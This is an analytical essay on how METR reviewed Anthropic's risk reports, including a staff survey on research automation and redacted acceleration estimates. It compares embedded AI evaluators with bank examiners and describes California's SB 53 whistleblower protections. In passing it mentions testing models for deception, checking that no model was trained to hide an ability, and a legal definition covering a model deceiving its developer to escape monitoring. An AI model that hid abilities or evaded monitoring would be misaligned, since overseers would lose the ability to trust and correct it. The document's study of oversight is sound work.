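During the pilot, METR asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents behind it, such as the system card, the technical and safety description that a company publishes with a model. According to METR, Anthropic said that its whistleblowing policies covered the risk report and that it had received no reports of non-compliance with the Responsible Scaling Policy related to sabotage risk.

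Anthropic's answer that it had received no reports of non-compliance addressed only part of the question. An employee who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 2% when the company calls it very low has not necessarily seen anyone break a policy. That employee might argue with the authors, give up, or never raise the matter, and Anthropic's answer could still be true.

METR also tried to check Anthropic's answers with employees. It had asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions about the model, such as that nobody had trained it to hide an ability, and to let employees see the responses so that anyone who knew an answer was false could notice. METR also asked to interview staff who had not yet seen the responses. Anthropic invited volunteers over Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed one person and found no substantial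 inconsistencies between that person's account and the company's. One interview can reveal a gross misstatement, but it is poor evidence of whether staff in general felt free to disagree.

### The survey of 16 employees

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. A model with that ability might speed up the development of its successors, perhaps faster than people could make them safe. Finding that Opus 4.6 had crossed this threshold would also have brought heavier obligations under the Responsible Scaling Policy. Most of Anthropic's automated tests were no longer useful because the model scored close to the maximum, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

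Respondents judged whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model act on its own). Five gave answers that implied higher risk, and Anthropic contacted them again. The table combines figures that METR took from the Opus 4.6 system card with what Anthropic later told METR.

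| Could Opus 4.6 replace an entry-level researcher? | First answers | After follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Already possible | 2 | 0 |
| Likely within three months | 3 | 0 |
| Unlikely within three months (under 50%) | 11 | 15 |
| Never directly answered | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic used the result in two documents published the same month. It wrote in its sabotage report on Opus 4.6, which rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible", that 0 of 16 participants thought the model could reach the threshold. In its wider risk report, it wrote that none of them believed the model met the threshold "as defined". Anthropic said the five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. It expected such judgements to become much more ambiguous.

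One of the five had never said that the threshold was not met. Anthropic counted this person's reply as a no and told METR that the person "was clearly answering something different". METR called this a miscount and rated it a significant issue. It said a more accurate summary would have been that one participant did not directly answer and the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after follow-up. METR had written in March that all five changed their answers to no, and learned otherwise only in later correspondence.

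Anthropic followed up by direct message only with the people whose answers pointed towards higher risk, so the follow-up could lower the number of such answers but not raise it. Eleven of the 16 respondents had chosen "unlikely". Some of them may also have misread the question, or might have changed their minds on reflection, but nobody asked them.

The wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the survey began with a statement to staff that it was one of the main inputs for ruling the threshold out or in. The key question appeared under a label about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. In Prendergast's model of yes men, workers adjust their reports towards what they guess the supervisor believes, and here the wording made that belief fairly clear. METR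 considered the effect plausible but classed it as a minor issue, and thought it reasonable in itself to tell people what the survey was for.

METR was more concerned about the answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which covered both a 45% chance and a 1% chance. If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a junior colleague, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them believed it met the threshold. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

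The sample was also small. Even if Anthropic had picked 16 people at random from a large research staff and all of them had sincerely said no, as many as 17% of their colleagues could have believed the opposite. A sample of 16 would miss a group that size about one time in twenty. METR also doubted that people can judge such things accurately. In its 2025 trial with experienced programmers, participants believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had slowed them by 19%.

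### Whether the follow-up put pressure on staff

In March, METR wrote that the follow-up might have pressed people to change their answers, and that it was very uncertain how much this mattered. By the time it finished reviewing the wider report in late April, it had received more information. It still thought that employees might feel more pressure to give a low-risk answer in conversation than in a survey, but it had no reason to expect that these exchanges had put strong pressure on anyone, though it had seen only summaries of them.

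The five may have been wrong at first. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research, so the follow-up moved the answers closer to METR's own view. A respondent who learns that the question meant a complete replacement for a colleague, not a very useful assistant, has a good reason to answer differently. But a respondent worried about seeming alarmist might be relieved to accept the same clarification. To tell which happened, an investigator would want to see the messages and, ideally, talk privately with each of the five.

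METR concluded that the evidence in the risk report was inadequate, and that on this evidence alone it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's claim that the risk was very low. METR accepted the claim because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the model's months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a key field of research. Anthropic had also privately given METR examples of the model's mistakes and figures on how much the company used it internally, which helped but were not enough.

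Much of that reassurance came after the original decision, since Anthropic could not have known in February that the model would spend the next few months in public use without incident. Its conclusion appears to have been right, but the argument it published at the time did not establish that conclusion. An employee who pointed this out in February might well have received little credit, even though the objection was sound.

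METR's handling of the miscount also shows how a real objection can drop out of a review's main findings for a harmless reason. METR reviewed the risk report as it stood on April 27 and wrote an updated review that allowed for the corrections it expected Anthropic to make. In the updated review, METR says it had no issues with how Anthropic presented the evidence, and it mentions the miscount only in a footnote and an appendix. Anyone who read only the main findings of that version would conclude that METR had been satisfied all along. METR advises readers to use the original review.

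### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its next risk report on August 14, 2026, covering the period up to July 15. It raised its risk rating from very low to low for misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model with important responsibilities might pursue aims its developers did not intend. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that the rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons had also worsened. That change came after Anthropic disclosed that it had overlooked, for eleven months, a gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for dangerous requests. The company was therefore willing to publish worse ratings of its own products three months before a stock market listing.

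Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at low, though less confidently than before. In the public text, it acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported this and Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote a large majority of the code merged into its production systems.

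By reporting that the factor was below two, Anthropic was telling readers that it had not reached its own warning threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the Responsible Scaling Policy in force from July sets a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. Anthropic meets it if its models are improving, or it expects them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating research, and not, for example, faster growth in computing power.

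The private version of the report was less definite. In it, Anthropic wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The company's central estimate was just below two, though it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator pointed to a factor of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" was a more informative description for the public than "less than two".

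Suppose the best estimate is 1.97 and a typical error is 0.3 in either direction, an error figure invented for illustration. The chance that the true factor exceeds two is then about 46%. If Anthropic had good reason to think the estimate too high and lowered it to 1.8, the chance would still be about 25%. "Not yet by a factor of 2" could be the company's honest best guess and still make readers far too confident that it had not crossed the threshold.

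METR's staff read the private text of Anthropic's risk report and objected to the impression Anthropic gave the public. In their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, they agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold by then. Anthropic could redact confidential details from the review.

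METR had reviewed the misalignment section two weeks earlier, under older terms that also let Anthropic block publication. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their work as relatively lightweight. They relied solely on the internal version of the report and had none of the wider access that METR was then getting for its study of research speed. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers say its feedback led to minor changes but did not alter any conclusion.

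Somebody at Anthropic wrote, or at least approved, the sentence about plausibly exceeding a factor of two. That uncomfortable judgement remained through internal drafting and reached an outside reviewer, but it did not appear in the public text. Anthropic had a commercial reason to keep many details of its research from competitors, but it is harder to see what a rival would gain from learning that "not yet by a factor of 2" meant "about 2, and possibly more". Whoever cut the sentence may have been thinking of competitors, publicity or just brevity, and the wording alone is not enough to tell which. An employee who had fought to include the sentence could have thought they had succeeded, even though the public learned nothing from it for nearly three months.

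Anthropic's public language had changed by then. Cotra reports that in the first week of November, the company wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. AI had presumably accelerated the research further since July. Companies can also be liable to investors for misleading statements in such a filing, so their lawyers have a strong reason to mention a risk that a risk report might play down.

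### Signs of disagreement, and a way to test for silence

The internal reviewers, Ziegler and Hubinger, may have held shares in Anthropic in 2025, while METR had no financial relationship with the company. All three endorsed the pilot's assessment of risk, which makes it less likely that Ziegler and Hubinger were hiding serious doubts about Opus 4. However, METR worked largely from evidence that Anthropic supplied, and reviewers with the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes. The agreement is weaker evidence that the internal reviewers were willing to dissent. If the risk really was very low, no reviewer had an alarming conclusion to suppress, and the pilot didn't test what would happen to an employee who reached one.

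Hubinger publicly warned about human extinction in September 2026, so he does not avoid alarming statements in general. But that warning is weak evidence of how he would treat a colleague's draft, because he could believe it and still think that one model from 2025 was nearly harmless.

Disagreement is easier to see at METR. Its companion study of Anthropic's research speed, also published on November 5, found that by October the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that most of the METR team held this view, and that the team would not have been surprised by a factor as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The next day, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study and had not seen the unredacted report, went further than her employer, writing under her own name that Anthropic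 appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

METR found that Anthropic's staff also disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees the Responsible Scaling Policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. In informal Slack polls answered with emoji, staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Staff were evidently willing to call the model powerful in front of colleagues, but praising a tool carries little career risk at the company that makes it, even when the same fact would count as bad news in a risk report.

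Outsiders have learned about these differences mostly through METR and mostly in retrospect. METR's *Updates* page lists five written reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. The two reviews of the August report appeared about nine and twelve weeks after the report. By then the authors and reviewers had settled or dropped many of their arguments.

Anthropic could test more directly whether its staff hold back by randomly assigning half the people in its next survey to answer anonymously and half to answer by name. If the anonymous group reported higher risk, fear of the consequences would be a likely reason. Sixteen people would be too few for this test. If five of them again gave worrying answers, chance alone would put at least four of the five in the anonymous half about 14% of the time. With 160 people and the same proportions, 40 of the 80 anonymous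 answers would be worrying, compared with 10 of the 80 named ones, and a gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

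## Outside evaluators inside AI labs, and the bank examiners they are compared with

METR's reviewers could criticise Anthropic's staff survey without risking their jobs, because Anthropic does not employ them. In spring 2026, however, Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing the criticism. It gave up that power over the six METR staff who began working inside the company in October, and it compared the new arrangement with regulators' practice of stationing examiners in large banks. Regulators have done this for decades, with mixed results.

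### From testing models to working in the office

Until recently, outside evaluation mostly meant testing a model. In its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the US and British government institutes among its testers. Those who assessed its o3 model had received early versions as well as the final launch candidates. OpenAI said that in later work outside teams applied their own methods, and that they had tested GPT-5 for deception, hacking and the planning of laboratory work, among other things. Testers like these learn what a model does when they prompt it, but much less about how the company uses the model internally or what its own researchers worry about.

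Reviewing a risk report requires more of that inside information, and companies at first wanted more control in return. METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report under a mutual nondisclosure agreement. It received supplementary documents on March 6, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft on April 14, and published the review in May. Anthropic could veto the whole review or remove sensitive information from it, though METR could tell readers about any removals. Anthropic did neither, even though METR called the evidence in the report inadequate.

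Reviewers who fear a veto may soften a draft in advance, even if the veto goes unused. METR's freedom to say throughout that the review was under way weakened Anthropic's veto, because outsiders would have had reason to ask why if no review had appeared. METR said at the time that it wanted later agreements to let companies redact reviews but not block them.

METR ran a pilot assessment of AI agents at four companies in February and March. None of the four could veto the public report, but each could withdraw without any announcement until it had approved the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore cannot know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR also sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response.

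METR openly described how its need for good relations with the companies had affected its work. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Leaving out weak claims is usually good practice, but METR described this alongside the effects of its working relationships, which suggests that it held flattering claims to a lower standard. METR stands by its conclusions, but its account is the clearest evidence that evaluators of AI companies adjust what they publish to keep access.

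### The terms since October 2026

The six METR staff at Anthropic have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR staff as they would with colleagues. Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may describe the redactions in public and say whether it thinks they are justified. But Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into one of the categories, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

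These terms apply to METR. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture and is talking to other organisations, including Hugging Face. Its evaluators other than METR get less access and more limited rights to publish. Evaluators know that a company that admits several of them on different terms can learn which are easiest to work with.

Under OpenAI's November 2026 agreements, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire each work within an agreed scope and can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Even a short delay can matter, because a warning that arrives after a launch can't affect the decision to launch.

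| | METR's review at Anthropic, spring 2026 | METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | OpenAI's four assessors, from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Extra documents and a shared Slack channel | Laptops, offices and internal tools, much like Anthropic's risk staff | Within the scope agreed with each assessor |
| Company veto | Yes | No | No |
| Redaction | Sensitive information | Narrow categories, applied by Anthropic | Confidential information |
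| Timing | Company review before publication | Company can check for redactions | OpenAI can request a delay |
| How it ends | When the review is finished | Anthropic can withdraw access | Stays end on agreed dates, such as after six weeks or four months |

METR takes no cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models. Anthropic's criterion for independence is that evaluators should own no equity in the company they assess, while OpenAI relies on protocols for conflicts of interest. Anthropic's criterion may make it harder for METR to recruit former Anthropic employees, an obvious source of talent. The lock-up after the stock market listing may prevent some of them from selling all their shares until spring 2027, and they would not meet the criterion until they had sold.

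### What METR could conclude about research at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 study of whether AI is speeding up research at Anthropic is a good test of what deep access can achieve. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for the eleven weeks to October 29, or about six months of one person's work. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. But they could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models, as Lorica noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

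Much of the published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

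METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic is now improving its models at twice the old rate, the rate without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, although it thought that factors other than AI had played a part in late 2025. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though some researchers at Anthropic told METR they had seen "signs of life". METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

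No one at Anthropic could veto METR's conclusion, so METR was able to publish one more worrying than the company's. Anthropic had said in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, whereas METR thought it plausible that the company had crossed its early warning threshold by mid-July. METR stated this disagreement in the first sentence of its summary.

### What readers lost through redaction

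Readers who have only the published figures will find it hard to choose between 1.1, which is barely an acceleration, and 2.9. METR settled on a figure near two, relying partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, including key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR listed these kinds of evidence in a table so that readers would know what they were missing, and wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

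METR said the redactions were sometimes hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. This limits the value of a right to complain about redactions. If METR says that a passage mattered, an outsider still cannot judge whether a rival developer could have used it. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, the chief policy officer of Hugging Face, said that inconsistent methods make evaluators' results hard to compare. She also said that repeating a test may require a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

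Redaction also leaves readers more dependent on METR's reputation. AP (2026) credited "an independent monitoring group" with the finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but when most of the best evidence is secret, readers have to take that independence largely on trust.

Anthropic redacted nothing from METR's spring review, though it could have vetoed the whole text, but it redacted a great deal from the November study. This is partly because METR had seen far more by November, so Anthropic had more to protect. Anthropic could also redact any non-public information from the November study, whereas the terms it described in October limit redaction to narrow categories. If Anthropic applies the October terms strictly, METR's next report should contain more of its evidence. But those categories include information about model architectures,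 and Anthropic decides what falls into them.

A company can also prevent a finding by narrowing the investigation, and a ban on vetoes cannot stop this because there is no finding yet to veto. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. METR had not reached any conclusion, so the decision is not evidence that Anthropic was hiding a bad result. But the public still has no independent figure for one of the simplest measures of how seriously an AI company takes safety.

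METR disclosed that one member of the team had received a job offer from Anthropic and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also wrote that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. These disclosures confirm that Anthropic is both a possible employer for METR's researchers and a source of access that METR needs.

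### The case against METR's independence

In September 2026, before Anthropic announced the new terms, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding evaluators such as METR in every leading AI company and said the idea had a precedent in banking. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, said flatly that it is not.

Gyges's main objection concerns personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI lab staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone they were auditing would normally have to withdraw, and thinks METR could not meet this standard at Anthropic. Gyges also argues that the managers who control an evaluator's career should have no such history with the company's managers. A METR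 researcher with no friends at Anthropic might still hesitate to embarrass a boss's friends there.

The donors' ties to the labs are harder to sort out. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the main funder of nonprofit work on AI risk, and its main funders are investors in Anthropic. It funded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR split off in 2023. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges adds that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but concedes this cannot be proved.

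Karnofsky contributed to Anthropic's pilot sabotage report of October 2025, which METR reviewed. METR's reviewers were therefore judging work by the former head of a foundation that had paid for their organisation's early development. No one has shown that this affected the review, and METR criticised parts of the report. Even so, an audit firm in the same position would have had to explain why it was suitable for the job.

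Gyges also objects that METR has too few people, that free use of AI models is worth millions of dollars even though METR would never resell it, and that Anthropic can remove METR if it becomes troublesome. METR's account of its pilot supports the last objection.

### What METR's funding can and cannot protect

METR is more financially secure than Gyges's criticism might suggest. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. That would cover salaries for about four years even if METR paid all of its roughly 35 members $503,000, the top salary it was advertising. The $10 million from RAND is about a seventh of the $71 million. METR could therefore lose the goodwill of any one AI company and still pay its staff.

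METR's refusal of cash from AI companies removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but its dependence on them for access is still a conflict. METR says that AI companies have provided access and free model use, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. Researchers who want to study unreleased models have to work with the few companies that have them, however well funded the researchers are.

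The donor problem may also grow. Many of the Anthropic staff and founders who have pledged shares to charity care about AI risk, so some of the money will probably go to organisations that work on it. Even if a nonprofit refuses money from Anthropic, more of its potential donors may come to hold Anthropic shares.

Gyges accuses METR of failing to correct the impression that it is like a regulator. But METR had said years earlier that it did not claim to have audited any company or to provide meaningful oversight, and that its priority was to develop the science of evaluation. The fairer complaint is that Anthropic now relies on METR for a role that METR once explicitly said it did not fill.

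Readers who distrust METR should discount its reassurances more than its warnings. Suppose a company is equally likely to have crossed a danger threshold or not, and an independent evaluator gives the right answer 80% of the time. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the evaluator is captured, meaning that it serves the company's interests and always reports that the company has not crossed the threshold. The table shows how confident a reader should be in the evaluator's answer.

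| Evaluator's finding | Evaluator known to be independent | Evaluator may be captured |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold crossed | 80% | 80% |
| Threshold not crossed | 80% | 60% |

In this example, a captured evaluator never reports a crossing, so a warning must come from an independent one and deserves full weight. On these assumptions, Gyges's criticism does little to weaken METR's finding that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold, but it casts more doubt on METR's agreement, in the same review, that catastrophic risk was low. This would change if METR also had a reason to exaggerate. Its donors presumably support it because they worry about AI, so it might eventually find it harder to raise money if it kept finding nothing alarming.

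### Deference at the New York Fed

Examiners from US regulators work year-round in the offices of the largest banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, William Dudley, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim to find out why its supervisors had not done more to prevent the crisis. Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University and a former banker, interviewed staff and delivered a confidential report in 2009. The official inquiry into the crisis later made the report public.

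Beim found that supervisors had deferred too much to the banks, looking for problems less aggressively and following them up less forcefully. One employee told Beim's team, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in."

Much of the problem lay in relations among the Fed's own staff. Employees described long efforts to reach consensus and a reluctance to disagree with managers. "Until I know what my boss thinks, I don't want to tell you," one said. This behavior closely resembles Prendergast's model of yes men. An examiner who wants nothing from the bank can therefore still hold back a dissenting finding. Beim recommended hiring people who would challenge the prevailing view, even if some had disruptive personalities.

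Beim's evidence has limits. The employees were looking back after a disaster, when earlier warnings seemed more important than they had at the time, and he had no comparison group of examiners who worked away from the banks. Still, the staff had little to gain by criticising their own institution, and they described a problem that the Fed's legal powers had not prevented.

### Carmen Segarra and Goldman Sachs

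The New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with experience in bank compliance, in October 2011. She joined the team examining Goldman Sachs and concluded that the bank had no company-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met the Fed's guidance. Segarra says her superiors pressed her to change this finding and dismissed her in May 2012 for refusing. The New York Fed rejected her allegations about its supervision and said it dismissed her entirely because of her performance.

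Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life published excerpts in 2014. In one excerpt, examiners discussed how to question Goldman about a transaction with the Spanish bank Santander that some of them found troubling. A colleague said, "we don't want to discourage Goldman from disclosing these types of things". The Fed had a legal right to the information, but its examiner still worried that the bank might not volunteer it. METR has no such right, so it has much more reason to worry.

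In another recording, Segarra's manager told her that he was not questioning her knowledge or her assessments, and that the problem was "really about how you are perceived". A manager might reasonably say this to a capable but abrasive employee, but might also say it to one whose finding was sound but unwelcome. Regulators rarely learn for certain whether an examiner was right, so a manager's view of an examiner's manner can weigh heavily in a performance review, and examiners who often dissent will tend to seem difficult.

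The recordings show examiners being cautious with Goldman, but neither they nor the courts established why the Fed fired Segarra. She sued under a law that protects employees of bank regulators who report violations of laws or regulations. A judge dismissed the case in 2014 because the guidance she accused Goldman of breaching was only advisory, and an appeals court agreed in 2015.

### Where bank regulators go next

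*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) used a large sample of publicly available CVs from US bank regulators to track moves between regulation and private employers. More people left regulation for private employers when enforcement was intense, though moves into regulation increased by more. If examiners went easy on banks in return for later jobs, one would instead expect more of them to move to banks when enforcement was light.

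They thought this was more consistent with what they called regulatory schooling. Strict or complicated regulation makes people who understand it more valuable to banks, so an ambitious regulator may have a reason to be demanding. An AI evaluator might similarly impress future employers by finding a flaw everyone else had missed. That would be a career incentive to dissent, like the one that leads newcomers to exaggerate in Prendergast and Stole's model.

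The study is reassuring about simple exchanges of leniency for jobs, but it is less informative about individual judgement, because Lucca and colleagues compared flows of workers and enforcement across states. They did not observe whether particular examiners were gentler with future employers, and the quiet deference that Beim described might never appear in enforcement figures. They also found that regulators lost more staff to the private sector during booms, and that more educated people had especially short careers in regulation. AI companies are booming now and pay very well, so retaining experienced evaluators may be harder than ensuring that they report honestly.

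*Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by the same three economists and Sumit Agarwal, compared federal and state examiners' judgements of the same banks. The two regulators took turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, so the banks could not choose the more lenient one. Federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often as state examiners did. Agarwal and colleagues attributed the difference partly to state regulators' concern for the local economy and, to some extent, to their smaller resources, and found no support for the revolving door as an explanation. An examiner's employer can therefore greatly affect the findings even when the prospect of a job at the bank does not.

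Bank examiners who move to industry sometimes pass confidential information to their new employers. Goldman hired Rohit Bansal, a former New York Fed examiner, in 2014, and he obtained confidential supervisory documents from a former colleague who was still at the Fed. Goldman paid $50 million in 2015 to settle the matter with New York State's financial regulator. METR has now agreed to work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so each company has a legitimate reason to ask what a departing evaluator might tell the other.

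### The cooling-off rule

Congress restricted the jobs bank examiners can take after leaving their posts, following a scandal at Riggs Bank in Washington. The government's lead examiner there had gone to work for the bank in 2002, and Senate investigators later criticised the bank's handling of suspicious accounts, including those of the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet. A law passed in 2004 bars senior examiners from taking paid work from a bank for a year after leaving if they had continuing responsibility for it during at least two of their last twelve months in the job. In 2016 the Federal Reserve widened its definition of a senior examiner to include more members of its supervisory teams.

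The one-year wait applies only to senior examiners and only to the bank they examined, so one who leaves Goldman's team can join JPMorgan the next day. The wait also matters less to someone who has another good job to go to in the meantime. A similar rule for AI evaluators would prevent someone who assessed Anthropic from moving there immediately, but OpenAI could still hire that person at once.

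Under separate federal rules, Reserve Bank employees who are negotiating for a job with a bank must stay out of matters that affect that bank's financial interests. When a METR researcher had a job offer from Anthropic, METR had a colleague review the researcher's work. That may catch a biased calculation, but it is less likely to reveal a question the researcher chose not to ask.

### How far the comparison with banks holds

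Amodei's comparison is apt in one respect, because both kinds of evaluator work among the people they assess and can learn things that never appear in a formal submission. The numbers are also less lopsided than Gyges implies. In 2012 about 110 examiners from the New York Fed and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency worked at JPMorgan, which had about 260,000 employees. That was about one examiner for every 2,400 employees, compared with one METR evaluator for every 900 or so at Anthropic. Despite the size of the JPMorgan team, none of its examiners was stationed in the unit that lost more than $6 billion that year in the "London Whale" affair.

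The legal difference is much greater. A bank cannot refuse an examination or end one because it dislikes the examiner. Examiners are entitled to see its records and can question its staff under oath, and deliberately obstructing them is a federal crime. Their ratings can raise a bank's deposit insurance premiums and impede a merger. Their agencies can order a bank to stop a practice, fine it or remove its executives. They can also refer a case to prosecutors, but only a court can imprison someone, so Gyges slightly overstates their power in writing that bank regulators will send people to prison.

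METR has none of these powers at Anthropic. It cannot insist on seeing a document, reinstate a check the company has dropped, or delay a model's release. Its main advantage over a bank examiner is that it can speak publicly. Bank examination reports and ratings are confidential by law, so outsiders seldom learn of a disagreement between an examiner and a bank unless it leads to formal action. METR can publish its disagreement within weeks. Since publicity is the only pressure it can apply, redactions weaken METR more than they would weaken a regulator, which can act on evidence the public never sees.

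Bank supervision seems to reduce risk despite the deference that Beim found. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser compared banks that were among the largest in their Federal Reserve district, and so received more attention from supervisors, with similar banks that ranked lower in other districts. The more closely supervised banks had safer loans and steadier earnings, but did not grow more slowly or make less profit. Because their supervisors could require changes, the result does not show how much attention alone would achieve at an AI company.

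A government could give AI evaluators some of the powers they lack and pay them without going through the companies. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic aimed to propose by December 15, 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

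## Legal protection for staff who assess AI risk

Most American whistleblower laws protect only reports of illegal conduct. The Right to Warn signatories had criticised this limit, and it was part of why Carmen Segarra lost her lawsuit. California partly removed the limit with SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, whose protections for staff took effect on January 1, 2026 (CalMatters, 2025).

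### What SB 53 gives an internal evaluator

SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). These incidents include a catastrophe caused by a model, a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. The definition fits most internal evaluators. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* concludes that it probably covers most staff whose work relates to AI safety, but that courts may have to decide about others, such as information security staff.

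The employer must also be a "frontier developer", meaning it has used or plans to use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. In January 2026, LawAI could publicly identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers, although Anthropic had already published a plan for complying with the law.

A covered employee can report a breach of SB 53's transparency rules or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The transparency rules require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and they bar all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An employee can report a danger even if no one has broken a law. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than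 $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition applies only if the model contributes by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses such a problem, but does not have to be right. A foreseeable risk is enough, so the law's text does not support San Francisco Public Press's report that warnings made before harm occurs are unprotected.

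The report must go to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also offer covered employees an anonymous internal channel. These developers must update the person who made the report every month and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, but must not share a report with any officer or director accused in it.

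Internal reporting channels can be useful. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, found that US companies whose staff used these systems more often later faced fewer lawsuits and paid smaller settlements. But anonymity is hard to protect on a small team, where a detail about one test may identify the person who ran it. LawAI also noted that SB 53 lets an employee use the anonymous channel with a good-faith belief, but requires reasonable cause for protection from retaliation. Someone who reports an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore be identified and have no legal claim against retaliation.

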